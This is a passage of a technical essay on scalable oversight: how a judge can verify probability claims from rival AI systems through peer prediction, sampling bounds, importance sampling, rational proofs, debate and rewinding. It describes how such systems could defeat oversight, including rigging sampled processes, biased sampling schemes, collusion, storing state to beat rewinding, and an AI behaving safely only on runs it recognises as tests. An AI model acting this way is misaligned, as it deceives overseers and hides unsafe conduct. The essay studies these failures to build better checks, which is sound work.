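Lehmann reviews more than 25 mechanisms for rewarding honest answers when the truth can't be checked, and concludes that there is too little evidence to recommend any of them yet. Most are so complicated that participants can't tell how their answers affect their pay. In many experiments on the Bayesian truth serum, researchers therefore just told participants that honesty would earn them the most. This usually made participants more honest, but it tested their trust in the researchers rather than the payment rule itself. AI systems are better able to work out the rule themselves, so they are also better able to find the equilibria that pay more than honesty.

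Two experiments tried simpler markets that are settled by their own prices. In the first, traders with play money estimated the share of black balls in an urn, and the self-settling market was as accurate as an ordinary one. Few of the traders passed a test on the rules, so they may not have noticed the difference between the two markets. The second experiment had only 78 participants. Its self-settling markets did slightly worse than the ordinary one, and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

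Peer prediction has done better with language models. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), a small model called the expert estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after seeing another participant's answer. The second participant's score is how much the logarithm of that probability rises. The idea is that a true and informative answer helps the expert predict what others will say, including their mistakes.

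Researchers first trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, without using the correct answers. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model used for scoring had only 0.135 billion parameters. Having a seven-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly worked less well. In separate tests, direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction still worked when they were more than 100 times the expert's size.

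That is encouraging for a weak judge, but the training setup had four participants, and only one had instructions to deceive. With just A and B, the comparison can't show which is honest. If the expert's probabilities are coherent, A's answer raises the probability of B's by the same factor as B's raises the probability of A's, so both get the same score. A third participant could break the tie, but only if it isn't colluding with one of the others. The theorems cover a participant that deceives alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion largely to future research.

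The judge can avoid some of these problems by having people or systems it trusts give the reference answer. Srinivasan and colleagues note that *k* trusted reporters at the end of the market would keep the earlier ones honest. Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, similarly compares groups of forecasters with each other. Each group earns more the closer its median forecast is to another group's median. This is the method of predicting other forecasters' judgements described earlier for questions about the distant future.

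Lehmann describes two experiments with it. In the first, 1,284 people recruited online completed ten forecasting tasks. Some received a fixed payment, some were paid according to a proper score, and some were told that they would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of a team of superforecasters. The third group was significantly more accurate than the people on fixed payment, and slightly but not significantly less accurate than those paid by proper score. It spent as much time and consulted as many sources as the proper-score group. In the second experiment, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how various policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The teams' medians were fairly similar, but nobody could check whether they were right.

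As Lehmann points out, participants in the first experiment predicted experts who earned proper scores, so the experiment didn't test two groups predicting each other. The participants probably regarded those experts as better forecasters than themselves. A judge can't rely on disputants seeing the panel that way when they know more than the panel does. Suppose disputant A has evidence that raises its probability from 0.2 to 0.7, and thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the panel will find the same evidence and also say 0.7. Otherwise the panel will say 0.2. If A receives a Brier score against the panel's number, its best report is 0.325, and the judge never hears most of what A knows. If A can show the panel its evidence before the panel forecasts, it no longer has to guess whether the panel will find it, but the panel must then be able to tell good evidence from bad.

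## Checking a probability by drawing samples

Some disputes are about a process that the judge can run but can't analyse. In the *Freeciv* example, suppose A says that one side has a 0.7 chance of winning from a saved game and B says 0.4. The judge can't calculate the chance from the rules, but it can play the game forward many times and count the wins. With enough runs, it doesn't need payments or a panel of experts.

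### How many runs the judge needs

In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published a bound that tells the judge how many runs are enough. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general version, which covers any sum of independent quantities that each stay within a fixed range. For *N* independent runs that each end in a win or a loss, it becomes

P(the observed win rate exceeds the true probability by *t* or more) ≤ exp(−2*Nt*²).

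The same limit applies to a win rate that falls short by *t* or more.

Suppose the judge does 100 runs and backs A if the side wins more than 55 of them. If one of the two numbers is right, the judge can pick the wrong system only if the observed win rate differs from the true probability by at least 0.15. The chance of that is at most exp(−4.5), or 1.1 per cent, in each direction, and three more runs bring this bound below 1 per cent. The bound is loose because it has to hold for every process. The actual chance of a wrong verdict here is about 0.1 per cent in each direction.

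The number of runs grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two forecasts. For the same 1 per cent limit, separating 0.7 from 0.6 takes about 920 runs, and separating 0.70 from 0.69 takes about 92,000.

A judge who is sure that one of the two numbers is right can multiply likelihood ratios instead and stop when the odds reach 100 to 1, which takes about 25 runs on average. Doing all hundred runs can show the judge that both systems are wrong. For example, if the side wins 55 times, the judge should reject both numbers, because either one would produce a result that far off at most 1.1 per cent of the time.

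### Rare events

In 1,000 runs, an event with a probability of 1 per cent happens about ten times and an event with a probability of 0.1 per cent happens about once, which is enough of a difference for the judge to tell them apart. If the judge chooses the higher probability when it sees at least four events and the lower one otherwise, it is wrong about 1 per cent of the time when the higher probability is correct and about 2 per cent of the time when the lower one is.

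Checking smaller probabilities takes far more runs. Suppose a company's language model will handle a million requests a day. A says the model will reveal a password once in a million requests, and B says once in ten million. The company would have about one leak a day if A is right and one every ten days if B is right. The judge needs ten million runs to see about ten leaks if A is right and one if B is right. Hoeffding's bound is too loose to be useful here. It would require about 11 trillion runs, because it doesn't account for how little a rare event's count varies.

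*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with events as rare as one in a billion, such as a model outputting one particular word. Plain sampling is infeasible for events this rare, since the judge would need ten billion runs to see about ten of them.

### Making the rare event common

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by simulating an altered process in which the event happens often. The judge corrects for the change by weighting each hit by the probability of that run under the real process divided by its probability under the altered one.

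Suppose a machine has 20 switches, each equally likely to be on or off, and fails if all 20 are on. The probability of failure is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. If the judge simulates switches that are on 90 per cent of the time, the machine fails in 12 per cent of runs. The judge then counts each failure as (0.5/0.9)²⁰, or 7.8 millionths, instead of 1. A thousand runs produce about 122 failures and an estimate that is typically within 9 per cent of the true probability.

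The method works well only if the altered process produces every likely form of the event, and a system that proposes the alteration can exploit this. Suppose the machine has three more switches and also fails if all 23 are off. The probability of failure is now 1/2²⁰ + 1/2²³, or about 1.07 in a million, so A's "one in a million" is nearly right. B, who says one in ten million, suggests simulating switches that are off 90 per cent of the time. In 1,000 runs, the judge sees about 89 failures, all with every switch off. The resulting estimate is 0.12 in a million, apparently accurate to within about 10 per cent, so the judge backs B.

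B's scheme is correct on average over infinitely many runs. A failure with the first 20 switches on would get a weight of about 95 trillion, but the judge would need about 10²⁰ runs to see one.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) warns of this kind of hidden underestimation, and *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) shows that general-purpose algorithms can cause it even when nobody intends to mislead. The usual safeguard is to estimate the error from the same samples and stop when it looks small. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) proves that this check is unreliable because, for any chosen tolerance, it will probably pass within a number of samples that doesn't depend on the process or the sampling scheme.

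A bad sampling scheme can more easily produce an estimate that is far too low than one that is far too high. The weights are never negative and the estimates average to the true probability, so an estimate can be ten or more times the true probability at most 10% of the time. The judge should therefore let the system that claims the higher probability propose a scheme too.

The judge can then combine the two schemes by drawing half the runs from each. It weights each hit by its real probability divided by its average probability under the two schemes. A hit's weight is at most twice what it would be under either scheme alone. If one scheme is good, the judge needs roughly twice as many runs as it would with that scheme alone, however bad the other one is. In the example, A would propose switches that are on 90 per cent of the time. A thousand combined runs would produce about 61 failures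 with the first 20 switches on and 44 with all 23 off, and the estimate would be close to 1.07 in a million.

This still fails if neither system can or will explain how the event can happen. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that importance sampling has to find actual inputs that cause the event, so it will probably return zero if they are hard to find. The paper proposes looking inside the model instead. One of its methods records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and splits each record into a part that pushes towards the rare output and a remainder. It then combines the first part from one input with the remainder from another. This gives up to a million combinations from 1,000 inputs, and some may produce the rare output even if none of the sampled inputs did.

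The pairing assumes that the two parts are independent, but the method ensures only that they are uncorrelated. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* notes that this difference can bias the estimate. A and B could dispute the independence assumption as easily as they dispute the probability.

### Paying for an exact answer with one sample

In some problems the judge needs more precision than any feasible number of runs can give. Azar and Micali (2012), in *Rational Proofs*, showed that a judge who pays for the answer can get an exact probability from a single sample. Their main example is counting the ways to satisfy a logical formula. A formula with *n* true-or-false variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, and the judge wants to know how many make it true. The method has three steps:

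1. The system reports a count, *y*, which amounts to claiming that a random assignment satisfies the formula with probability *q* = *y*/2ⁿ.
2. The judge tosses a coin for each variable and checks whether the resulting assignment satisfies the formula.
3. The judge pays 2 × (1 − the Brier penalty for *q*).

For example, the formula "(*u* or *v*) and (*u* or *w*)" is true for five of the eight assignments: the four in which *u* is true and the one in which *u* is false but *v* and *w* are both true.

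| Reported count | Payment if the sample satisfies the formula | Payment if it doesn't | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 5 (correct) | 1.72 | 1.22 | 1.53 |
| 6 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.25 |

The same argument works for a formula with 100 variables, which nobody could check assignment by assignment. The judge learns almost nothing about the count from one sample, but the system has to choose its report before it sees the sample, and reporting the correct count gives it the highest expected payment. Sampling alone is far less efficient. With 30 variables, Hoeffding's bound calls for about 10¹⁹ samples to determine the exact count, although there are only about a billion assignments.

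However, the judge never verifies the answer. Azar and Micali assume that the system can solve the problem and acts only to maximise its payment. Two such systems would report the same count, so if A reports that 70 per cent of assignments satisfy the formula and B reports 40 per cent, at least one of them doesn't fit the assumptions. The judge's single sample shifts the odds between the two answers by a factor of only 1.75 or 2. Azar and Micali leave open whether a judge can distinguish a system that has the answer from one that lacks the computing power to find it.

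### Losses too small to notice

With n variables, a system that miscounts by one assignment loses 2 × (1/2ⁿ)² on average. That is about 0.03 for three variables and about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ for 30. In the 30-variable case, the system would lose less than two trillionths of a dollar even if the judge paid in units of a million dollars. To make the mistake cost one dollar, the judge would have to offer payments of up to 2⁶⁰ dollars, which is more than a billion billion.

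If the judge wants to know whether more than half of the assignments satisfy the formula, miscounting by one can reverse the answer. A system with almost any outside interest in the result would accept the loss.

The system may also guess instead of counting. If it reports half of the assignments every time, it scores 1.50 without reading the formula. An honest count scores 1.58 on average when the true share is 0.7. A system that can answer twenty questions with "half" in the time it takes to count one will therefore score far more in total by guessing. Rewarding each system with its score minus its rival's removes this gain, provided the rival does the counting.

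Asking several questions in a row further weakens the incentive to answer honestly, because a system may lie on the first question to earn more on the later ones. Azar and Micali prevent this by making all the later payments together smaller than the least a system could lose by lying on the current question. With 30 variables, the second payment would be about a billionth of a billionth of the first. The judge could instead put each question to a different system.

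Morimae and Nishimura (2020), in *Rational proofs for quantum computing*, explain why a judge can't easily get a larger loss from such a simple method. Suppose the system sends only "yes" or "no", and the wrong answer earns noticeably less on average. The judge could then find the better-paying answer without asking the system, by running its own payment rule many times for each answer. For example, in the dispute over 0.7 and 0.4, reporting the wrong number under Azar and Micali's rule lowers the average payment by 0.18, out of a maximum of 2. That is enough to deter a wrong report, but about 100 runs would settle the dispute anyway.

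### Questioning more than one system

The systems lose much more for a wrong answer if the judge questions them at length. In *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, Chen and colleagues give a simple scheme for two systems that share their pay. Suppose the judge asks whether at least *k* assignments satisfy a formula. If the systems say no, the judge pays them 0.5 and stops. If they say yes, the judge questions them separately, using a known procedure that always accepts a true claim and accepts a false one at most a third of the time. The judge pays 1 if the claim passes and 0 if it fails.

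If the true answer is yes, the systems earn 1 for saying yes and 0.5 for saying no. If the true answer is no, they earn 0.5 for saying no and at most 1/3 on average for saying yes. A wrong answer therefore lowers their average reward by at least 1/6, however many variables there are. With a budget of a million dollars, a wrong answer would cost the systems more than 166,000 dollars on average. Under the single-sample method with the same budget and 30 variables, miscounting by one would cost them less than a trillionth of a dollar.

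The scheme covers any question for which a "yes" answer has a proof that the judge could check given exponential time, even if the proof is far too long to read. For this question, a list of *k* satisfying assignments is such a proof. Chen and colleagues also show that two systems and one exchange of questions and answers are enough to do everything a larger group could.

Sharing pay doesn't suit A and B, who are rivals. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2017), in *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs*, pay each system separately and reward the second for exposing the first. In their example, the judge wants to know whether it is possible to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match:

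- If A says no, it gets $1. If A says yes, it must submit a colouring, which the judge doesn't read.
- The judge asks B whether the colouring is valid. If B says yes, B gets $1 and A gets $2.
- If B says no, it must name two linked points with the same colour, and the judge checks only those two. If B is right, B gets $2 and A gets nothing. If B is wrong, B gets nothing and A gets $2.

B earns an extra dollar for exposing a bad colouring and loses a dollar for objecting to a good one. A can predict this, so it submits a colouring only if a valid one exists. Unlike earlier contests in which one system's gain is the other's loss, this method works without assuming that either system is always honest.

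This scheme assumes that A and B don't split the money. If no valid colouring exists, they earn $1 in total by being honest, but $3 if A submits a bad colouring and B approves it. The shared-pay scheme doesn't have this problem because it already treats the systems as a team, but the judge has to stop them from communicating during questioning.

*Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2018) shows how to turn a payment scheme into an ordinary test when the expected payments for all true claims are clearly separated from those for all false ones. The test replaces each payment with a chance of acceptance, so a payment of 0.8 out of 1 becomes an 80 per cent chance. It usually accepts true claims and rejects false ones, whatever the systems want.

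However, the strongest of these methods need the process written out in a form the judge can examine, such as a formula or a short program. The single-sample method needs only a process the judge can run, like the saved game.

### Who controls the samples

The judge must keep the sample secret until the systems have reported. A system that knows the sampled assignment satisfies the formula can report that all 2ⁿ assignments do and collect the maximum payment while telling the judge nothing. The same problem arises if the judge chooses the sample by a fixed public rule. Azar and Micali show that without randomness, their one-message method would work only for problems in which the judge can score a proposed solution directly, which almost certainly excludes counting.

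Morimae and Nishimura note that the judge could also cheat, by lying about the sample to avoid paying. A cryptographic commitment prevents this by fixing the sample before the system reports, without revealing it.

Campanelli and Datta, in *Fiat-Shamir Goes Rational*, found that two published rational proofs lose their guarantees when the judge saves time by letting a system generate the judge's random challenges. The system does this with a public hash function, a formula that turns any text into random-looking digits. In one attack, the system prepares an honest proof of a true claim and works out which few bits of the data the judge will read. It then changes a bit that the judge won't read, making the claim false, and still collects the full reward. Adding a fingerprint of all the data to the hash stops that attack, but Campanelli and Datta found others that still work.

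Ordinary simulations are vulnerable too if a disputant supplies the random numbers. Suppose the side in the saved game has a 0.4 chance of winning. A batch of 100 runs has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of favouring A's 0.7, but A can expect to find such a batch if it can run about a thousand in private.

The judge also has to fix the description of the process before the systems report. Suppose a model makes a certain mistake on 90 per cent of long documents and 30 per cent of short ones. Its error rate is 0.7 if two-thirds of the documents are long and 0.4 if one-sixth are. A and B could each be right about a different mixture, so whoever chooses the mixture decides the dispute. For the same reason, simulating a company's preparations for a share sale shows only how often the simulated company files. If A and B disagree about the real company, they may just disagree about the simulator's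 settings instead.

A system that can secretly change the process can win the dispute and also profit from it. Suppose the judge pays 100 times the difference between the two systems' Brier scores. If A rigs the saved game so that the side always wins, and then reports a probability of 1 against B's 0.4, A takes 36 from B.

The process being sampled may even include one of the disputants. Suppose B says that A breaks a safety rule in 40 per cent of its tasks, and A says 10 per cent. B is right about real tasks, but A recognises three-quarters of the judge's test runs and follows the rule in those, so it breaks the rule in only 10 per cent of tests. A hundred runs will support A's number, and more runs will only make the judge more confident in it. The judge would do better to sample at random from records of real tasks that A has already finished.

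## Splitting a probability into conditional steps

A judge who can't run or analyse a whole process may still be able to check one small part of it. The judge can therefore ask both systems to split their probabilities into steps, then look for the step on which they disagree. Suppose the company must clear seven steps before it can file, such as winning its board's approval and finishing an audit, and that it files once it has cleared them all. By the chain rule of probability,

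P(filing) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 given step 1) × … × P(step 7 given steps 1 to 6).

Splitting helps most when the AIs disagree about only one step. Suppose A and B agree that the other six steps contribute a factor of 0.74, but A gives the audit a chance of 0.95 and B gives it 0.54. Their totals are 0.70 and 0.40. The judge can ignore everything except the audit, which may also finish soon enough to serve as an early test, like the drug trial.

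The disagreement may instead be spread evenly across the steps. Seven steps at 0.95 multiply to 0.70 and seven at 0.88 multiply to 0.41, so A and B could reach their overall probabilities while differing by only seven percentage points at each step. The judge would need about 104 outcomes of the same kind to favour 0.95 over 0.88 by 20 to 1, compared with 16 for the original 0.7 and 0.4.

### How the list of steps can mislead the judge

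The total depends heavily on small differences at each step and on the number of steps:

| Chance at each step | 3 steps | 7 steps | 14 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.49 |

Few judges could say whether a board's approval has a chance of 0.8 or 0.9, yet using 0.9 instead of 0.8 for each of seven steps raises the total from 0.21 to 0.48. A system arguing for a low total can also divide the steps more finely. If B splits each of the seven steps in two and still gives 0.9 to each half, the total falls from 0.48 to 0.23, even though the two halves of a 0.9 step should average about 0.95.

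An honest forecaster can make a similar mistake by being cautious at every step. Each probability after the first should be conditional on the company having cleared the earlier steps. Suppose half of such companies are well organised and clear each step with probability 0.98, while the other half are badly organised and clear each with probability 0.62. Taken alone, each step has a 0.8 chance of being cleared, and multiplying seven of those gives 0.21. But a company that has cleared six steps is probably well organised, so its chance of clearing the seventh is 0.96. The true chance of clearing all seven is 0.45.

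The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. A well-known example is *Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom* (2015), in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Trump had to survive to become the Republican presidential nominee. Silver gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, or about 2 per cent overall. Trump won the nomination. His win alone can't prove that 2 per cent was wrong, but a candidate who had survived five stages would probably have been a strong favourite at the sixth.

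A list of steps can also leave out other routes to the same result. If the seven steps give a probability of 0.21, but 15 per cent of the companies that miss at least one step find another way to file, the probability should be 0.33.

Splitting an event into separate cases tends to push the number up instead. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler describe this effect in *Support Theory* (1994). In one of their experiments, participants put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58 per cent on average. Other participants gave 22 per cent to heart disease, 18 per cent to cancer and 33 per cent to other natural causes, a total of 73 per cent. Naming the cases reminds people of possibilities they overlook when they consider the event as a whole. So A can try to raise the judge's estimate of a filing by listing all the ways the company might file, and B can try to lower it by listing all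 the ways the company might not.

The judge can limit these tricks by making the systems agree on one list before they give any numbers. It can also ask for the probabilities of the cases on both sides and rescale them to add up to 1. If the ways of filing add up to 0.7 and the ways of not filing add up to 0.6, dividing by the total of 1.3 gives filing a probability of 0.54. To catch a system that splits steps too finely, the judge can ask in a separate session for the chance that several steps all happen. None of these methods exposes a system that lies consistently, so to catch one the judge has to check the steps themselves.

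### Debating one step at a time

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Their theory assumed both systems had unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) describes debates that an honest system can win with a realistic amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

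The simplest version covers arguments in which every step is either right or wrong. A writes out the whole argument, B names a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step and the earlier lines it depends on. B has no error to find if the argument is sound, but an unsound argument must contain at least one wrong step, which B can find by working through it.

This version relies on cross-examination, in which the judge and the debaters can question separate copies of A and B that can't communicate. With a language model, this only requires erasing the earlier messages from its context. The copies have to give consistent answers without knowing what the others said, which makes lying harder. The judge can also read just selected parts of the debate.

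Many steps have no single right answer, because people disagree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a human judgement as the answer of a randomly chosen person, so each possible answer has a probability. Suppose A claims that an argument containing such steps ends in "yes" with a probability of at least two-thirds, and B disputes this. The debate goes through the argument in order, doing the following at each step:

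1. A states the probability that this step comes out "yes", given the earlier results it depends on.
2. Separate copies of A and B each supply a random number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two numbers and subtracts 1 if the sum exceeds 1.
3. If the result is no higher than A's probability, the step comes out "yes". Otherwise it comes out "no".
4. B either lets the debate continue or stops it and contests A's probability.
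5. If B contests, the judge samples this one step many times. A wins if the share of "yes" answers is close enough to its probability, and B wins if it isn't.

If B never contests a step, the result of the last one decides the debate.

For example, if A states 0.75 and the two numbers are 0.62 and 0.85, they add up to 1.47. The result is the fractional part, 0.47, which is below 0.75, so the step comes out "yes". A can't steer the debate by always supplying a low number, because every result between 0 and 1 is equally likely as long as B's number is random and A can't see it in advance. B can't steer it either, for the same reason.

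Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. A follows a written plan, and one step is to leave out studies with clearly flawed methods. A leaves out one study and predicts that three-quarters of people would call it flawed. If B contests this, the judge asks human raters whether the study is flawed, and nobody has to check the rest of the review. A wins if close to three-quarters of the raters say it is.

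The same method can't directly settle whether the company will file, because the judge can't rerun the company's audit to see how often it finishes on time. As with a simulated company, the judge can only settle how often a written procedure for assessing the company would end in "yes". A step in that procedure might be to ask people whether a warning in the accounts looks serious, or to run a small simulation.

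### How small errors add up

A's stated probabilities will never be exactly right, and small errors at many steps could add up to a large error in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to meet a Lipschitz condition with some constant *K*, meaning that changing the probability of every answer by up to some small amount changes the probability of the conclusion by less than *K* times that amount.

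An average meets this condition easily. If the conclusion is the answer of one person drawn at random from 1,000, and each person's chance of saying "yes" rises by one percentage point, the chance that the conclusion is "yes" also rises by one point. *K* is therefore about 1. *K* is much larger if the conclusion depends on whether an odd number of people say "yes". If all 1,000 are certain to say "no", the chance of an odd number is zero. If each has a 0.1 per cent chance of saying "yes", it rises to 43 per cent, so *K* is at least 430. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that a conclusion this sensitive to small changes means little, since nobody can measure human opinion precisely enough to compute it.

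*K* determines how carefully the judge has to check a contested step. Let *d* be 150*K*, rounded up to a whole number. The judge draws

192*d*² log 100

samples, where log is the natural logarithm, and rejects A's probability if it differs from the observed share by 1/(4*d*) or more. When *K* is 1, *d* is 150. The judge then needs about 19.9 million samples, and the tolerance is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points.

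The sample count comes from a bound like Hoeffding's. The chance that the share observed in *N* samples misses the true probability by *s* or more is less than 2 exp(−*s*²*N*/3). Setting *s* to 1/(8*d*), half the tolerance, makes this 2 exp(−*N*/(192*d*²)), which equals 2 per cent when *N* is 192*d*² log 100. An honest A can also keep its estimate within 1/(8*d*) of the true probability, so it survives a challenge at least 98 per cent of the time. Hoeffding's bound would give the same guarantee with a sixth as many samples, about 3.3 million.

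The length of the argument doesn't appear in the formula, because B chooses which step to contest and the judge samples at most one step. The tolerance doesn't have to shrink for longer arguments either, since *K* already limits the combined effect of errors at all the steps. Misreports too small for B and the judge to detect go unpunished, but together they change the final probability by less than *K*/*d*, which is at most 1/150, however many steps the argument has.

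However, *K* can grow with the length of the argument, and it is high for a chain in which every step must hold. Suppose each of the seven steps towards a filing has a probability of 0.9. Raising them all to 1 raises the probability of the whole chain from 0.48 to 1, which is 5.2 times the change in each step. *K* must therefore be at least 5.2, and the judge would need about 540 million samples to check one contested step. The judge would do better to sample all seven steps directly. Debate saves the judge work on long arguments only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps.

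### What debate guarantees and what it costs

The guarantee has two parts, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that if the true probability of "yes" is at least two-thirds and A is honest, the judge's verdict is "yes" at least 60 per cent of the time, whatever B does. Soundness means that if the true probability is at most one-third and B is honest, the verdict is "yes" at most 40 per cent of the time, whatever A does.

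These percentages aren't close to 100 and 0 because the argument's result is random. Even if both systems were honest, a claim with a probability of two-thirds would come out "yes" only two-thirds of the time. The judge can repeat the debate and take the majority verdict, and about 230 debates are enough to bring the chance of a wrong verdict below 1 per cent.

The guarantee covers A's 0.7 but not B's 0.4, which lies between one-third and two-thirds. The proof still works for these numbers. If 0.7 is right and A is honest, the verdict is "yes" at least 66 per cent of the time. If 0.4 is right and B is honest, it is "yes" at most about 45 per cent of the time. The judge can tell the two cases apart by repeating the debate and counting the verdicts.

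Google DeepMind has also published *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, a proof of the result checked by the computer program Lean. The Lean proof uses different constants, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust its constants if in doubt. It proves that the protocol is correct and counts the questions each participant asks, but it doesn't cover the other computing resources the protocol needs.

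The main drawback is that A has to write out the full argument step by step, in a form that people could check in full if they had enough time. The debate spares the judge from reading it all, but it doesn't help when a system can't put how it reached a conclusion into checkable steps. The judge doesn't need to supply the plan. A can propose its own with a justification, and B can contest any step of that too.

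The debaters also have a lot of work to do. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* says the honest system needs at most a logarithmic factor more computation than solving the problem takes, but this leaves out a large constant. In the proof, an honest system estimates each probability from 192*d*² log(100*T*) samples, where *T* is the number of steps. With a million steps and *K* = 1, that is about 80 million samples per step. The systems draw these samples from their own predictions of what people would say, so they don't need to ask anyone.

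The judge has to ask people, and at ten seconds per answer, 19.9 million answers would take one person about 28 years of full-time work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues intend the human answers for training, in which A and B learn by debating each other. Once the systems are in use, the judge relies on A's answer unless B objects, and nobody consults human raters. The judge then depends on training having made both systems honest and B good at spotting A's errors.

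The protocol allows for random disagreement among raters, but if most raters make the same mistake, A wins by predicting it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the oracle answers some questions incorrectly. They also assume that an honest B can find the faulty step, an assumption that fails if an argument hides an error neither system can locate.

The judge also needs time to read the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) introduces a separate measure for this, the smallest number of bits of a debate that a judge must inspect to decide it correctly.

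### Checking one system without a rival

Debate needs at least one honest system, which a judge may not have. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) also object in *How to Avoid Debate* that the two systems need equal abilities and the right incentives to argue. They ask whether a judge could check a single untrusted system instead.

No method can do this efficiently for every argument. If the conclusion depends on a million human answers all being right, one wrong answer is enough to reverse it, so the judge has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore study robust arguments, whose conclusions stay the same even if a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. They consider this a natural requirement when the answers come from people, who make mistakes anyway.

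In the paper's most efficient method for robust arguments, A works through the whole argument and records every question it asks the oracle and the answer. A sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of this record, which prevents A from changing it later. A then uses an established cryptographic proof to show that the recorded answers lead to its conclusion. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, makes A reveal them, and asks the oracle the same questions.

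If A's conclusion is false, more than a fraction ε of its recorded answers must be wrong. If ε is 0.05 and the judge checks 40 entries, the chance that it misses every wrong answer is at most 0.95⁴⁰, or 13 per cent. With 90 entries, the chance falls below 1 per cent. These numbers don't depend on how long the record is.

Requiring robustness rules out some of the arguments the judge most wants to check. If an argument has seven steps that must all hold, one wrong answer can reverse the conclusion, so the judge can't safely skip any step. The judge could make each step more robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer, as Chen and colleagues suggest. In debate, a single wrong step isn't a problem as long as B points it out.

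Chen and colleagues also have a method for arguments that aren't robust, provided the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial. A commits to one polynomial encoding its questions and another encoding the answers, and the judge checks a single random point. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points, so a false record will almost certainly fail at a point drawn from a much larger range. A database can be encoded as a low-degree polynomial, but no such formula is known for human judgement. Chen and colleagues report no experiments with either method and leave open which realistic tasks are robust enough.

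The cryptographic methods are secure only against systems with limited computing power, and they rely on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) question whether relying on such assumptions is prudent now that AI is putting them under increasing scrutiny. They avoid cryptography by using the judge's control over the computer that runs A.

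The judge saves a copy of A's state after A has worked out its record, asks for one entry, then restores the saved state before asking for the next. A can't remember the earlier questions, so it can't adjust its answers to fit them, and they are as fixed as if A had written them all down in advance. As with the cryptographic method, the argument must be robust, and the number of questions the judge asks the oracle is roughly proportional to 1/ε.

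The method fails if A can store anything outside the state that the judge restores, such as a note in a file. It also assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. Randomly chosen raters don't do this, although a recorded set of their answers would.

Guan and colleagues tested how many resources their method needs, using images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that predicts the digit from only six of an image's lit pixels and is right 59 per cent of the time. The claim to check was that the classifier assigned most of a large set of these six-pixel views to a particular digit. They used 50 images, with sets ranging from 256 views per image to 67 million, though a few images had too few distinct views for the largest sets.

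At every size, the judge needed to check only about 74 to 80 of the classifier's answers. About 31 per cent of the answers would have had to be wrong to reverse a typical result, so each random check would miss a false record at most 69 per cent of the time. The chance that 77 checks would all miss it is less than one in a trillion. With 67 million views, the judge finished in 12 per cent of the time a direct count of all the answers would have taken, but the system being checked took about 60 times as long as a direct count.

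Guan and colleagues measured the resources the method used when every system was honest, on images they had chosen for their robust results. They acknowledge that the judge didn't need the system, because it could have estimated the majority by sampling about as many views itself. The same is true of a dispute about how often a saved game ends in a win. The method becomes useful when the answers are used for more than a count, for example when some of them determine which questions to ask next.

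*Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation (2026)* goes further by having the system maintain a proof as it works, which the judge can check without exchanging any messages with the system. But the paper also finds a new limit on public checks that involve no random choices, and this limit applies even to robust arguments.

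## When neither system can find the error: prover-estimator debate

In an ordinary debate, an honest system wins by finding the faulty step in its rival's argument, but sometimes it can't find one. Suppose A claims that a number is prime, meaning that only 1 and the number itself divide it exactly, when it is really the product of two very large primes. Both systems can run the Miller–Rabin test, which quickly shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. One factor must be smaller than the number's square root, so A splits the numbers from 2 to the square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of the ten claims is false. B can't identify it without narrowing down where the factor is, and no published method can do that for a number this large.

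B can only guess which range contains the factor. A then splits that range into ten smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. After six rounds, there is a one in a million chance that B's chosen range still contains the factor, and the judge has almost certainly seen A defend a true statement.

Barnes and Christiano (2020) use a similar example in *Debate update* to introduce what they call obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which of the argument's many steps are wrong. Only a few are, so checking steps at random is unlikely to find one.

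The judge can't side with B whenever B claims there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest B could claim the same about any long, sound argument. Checking individual steps would rarely help the judge tell a sound argument from an obfuscated one, because almost all the steps in the obfuscated argument are correct too.

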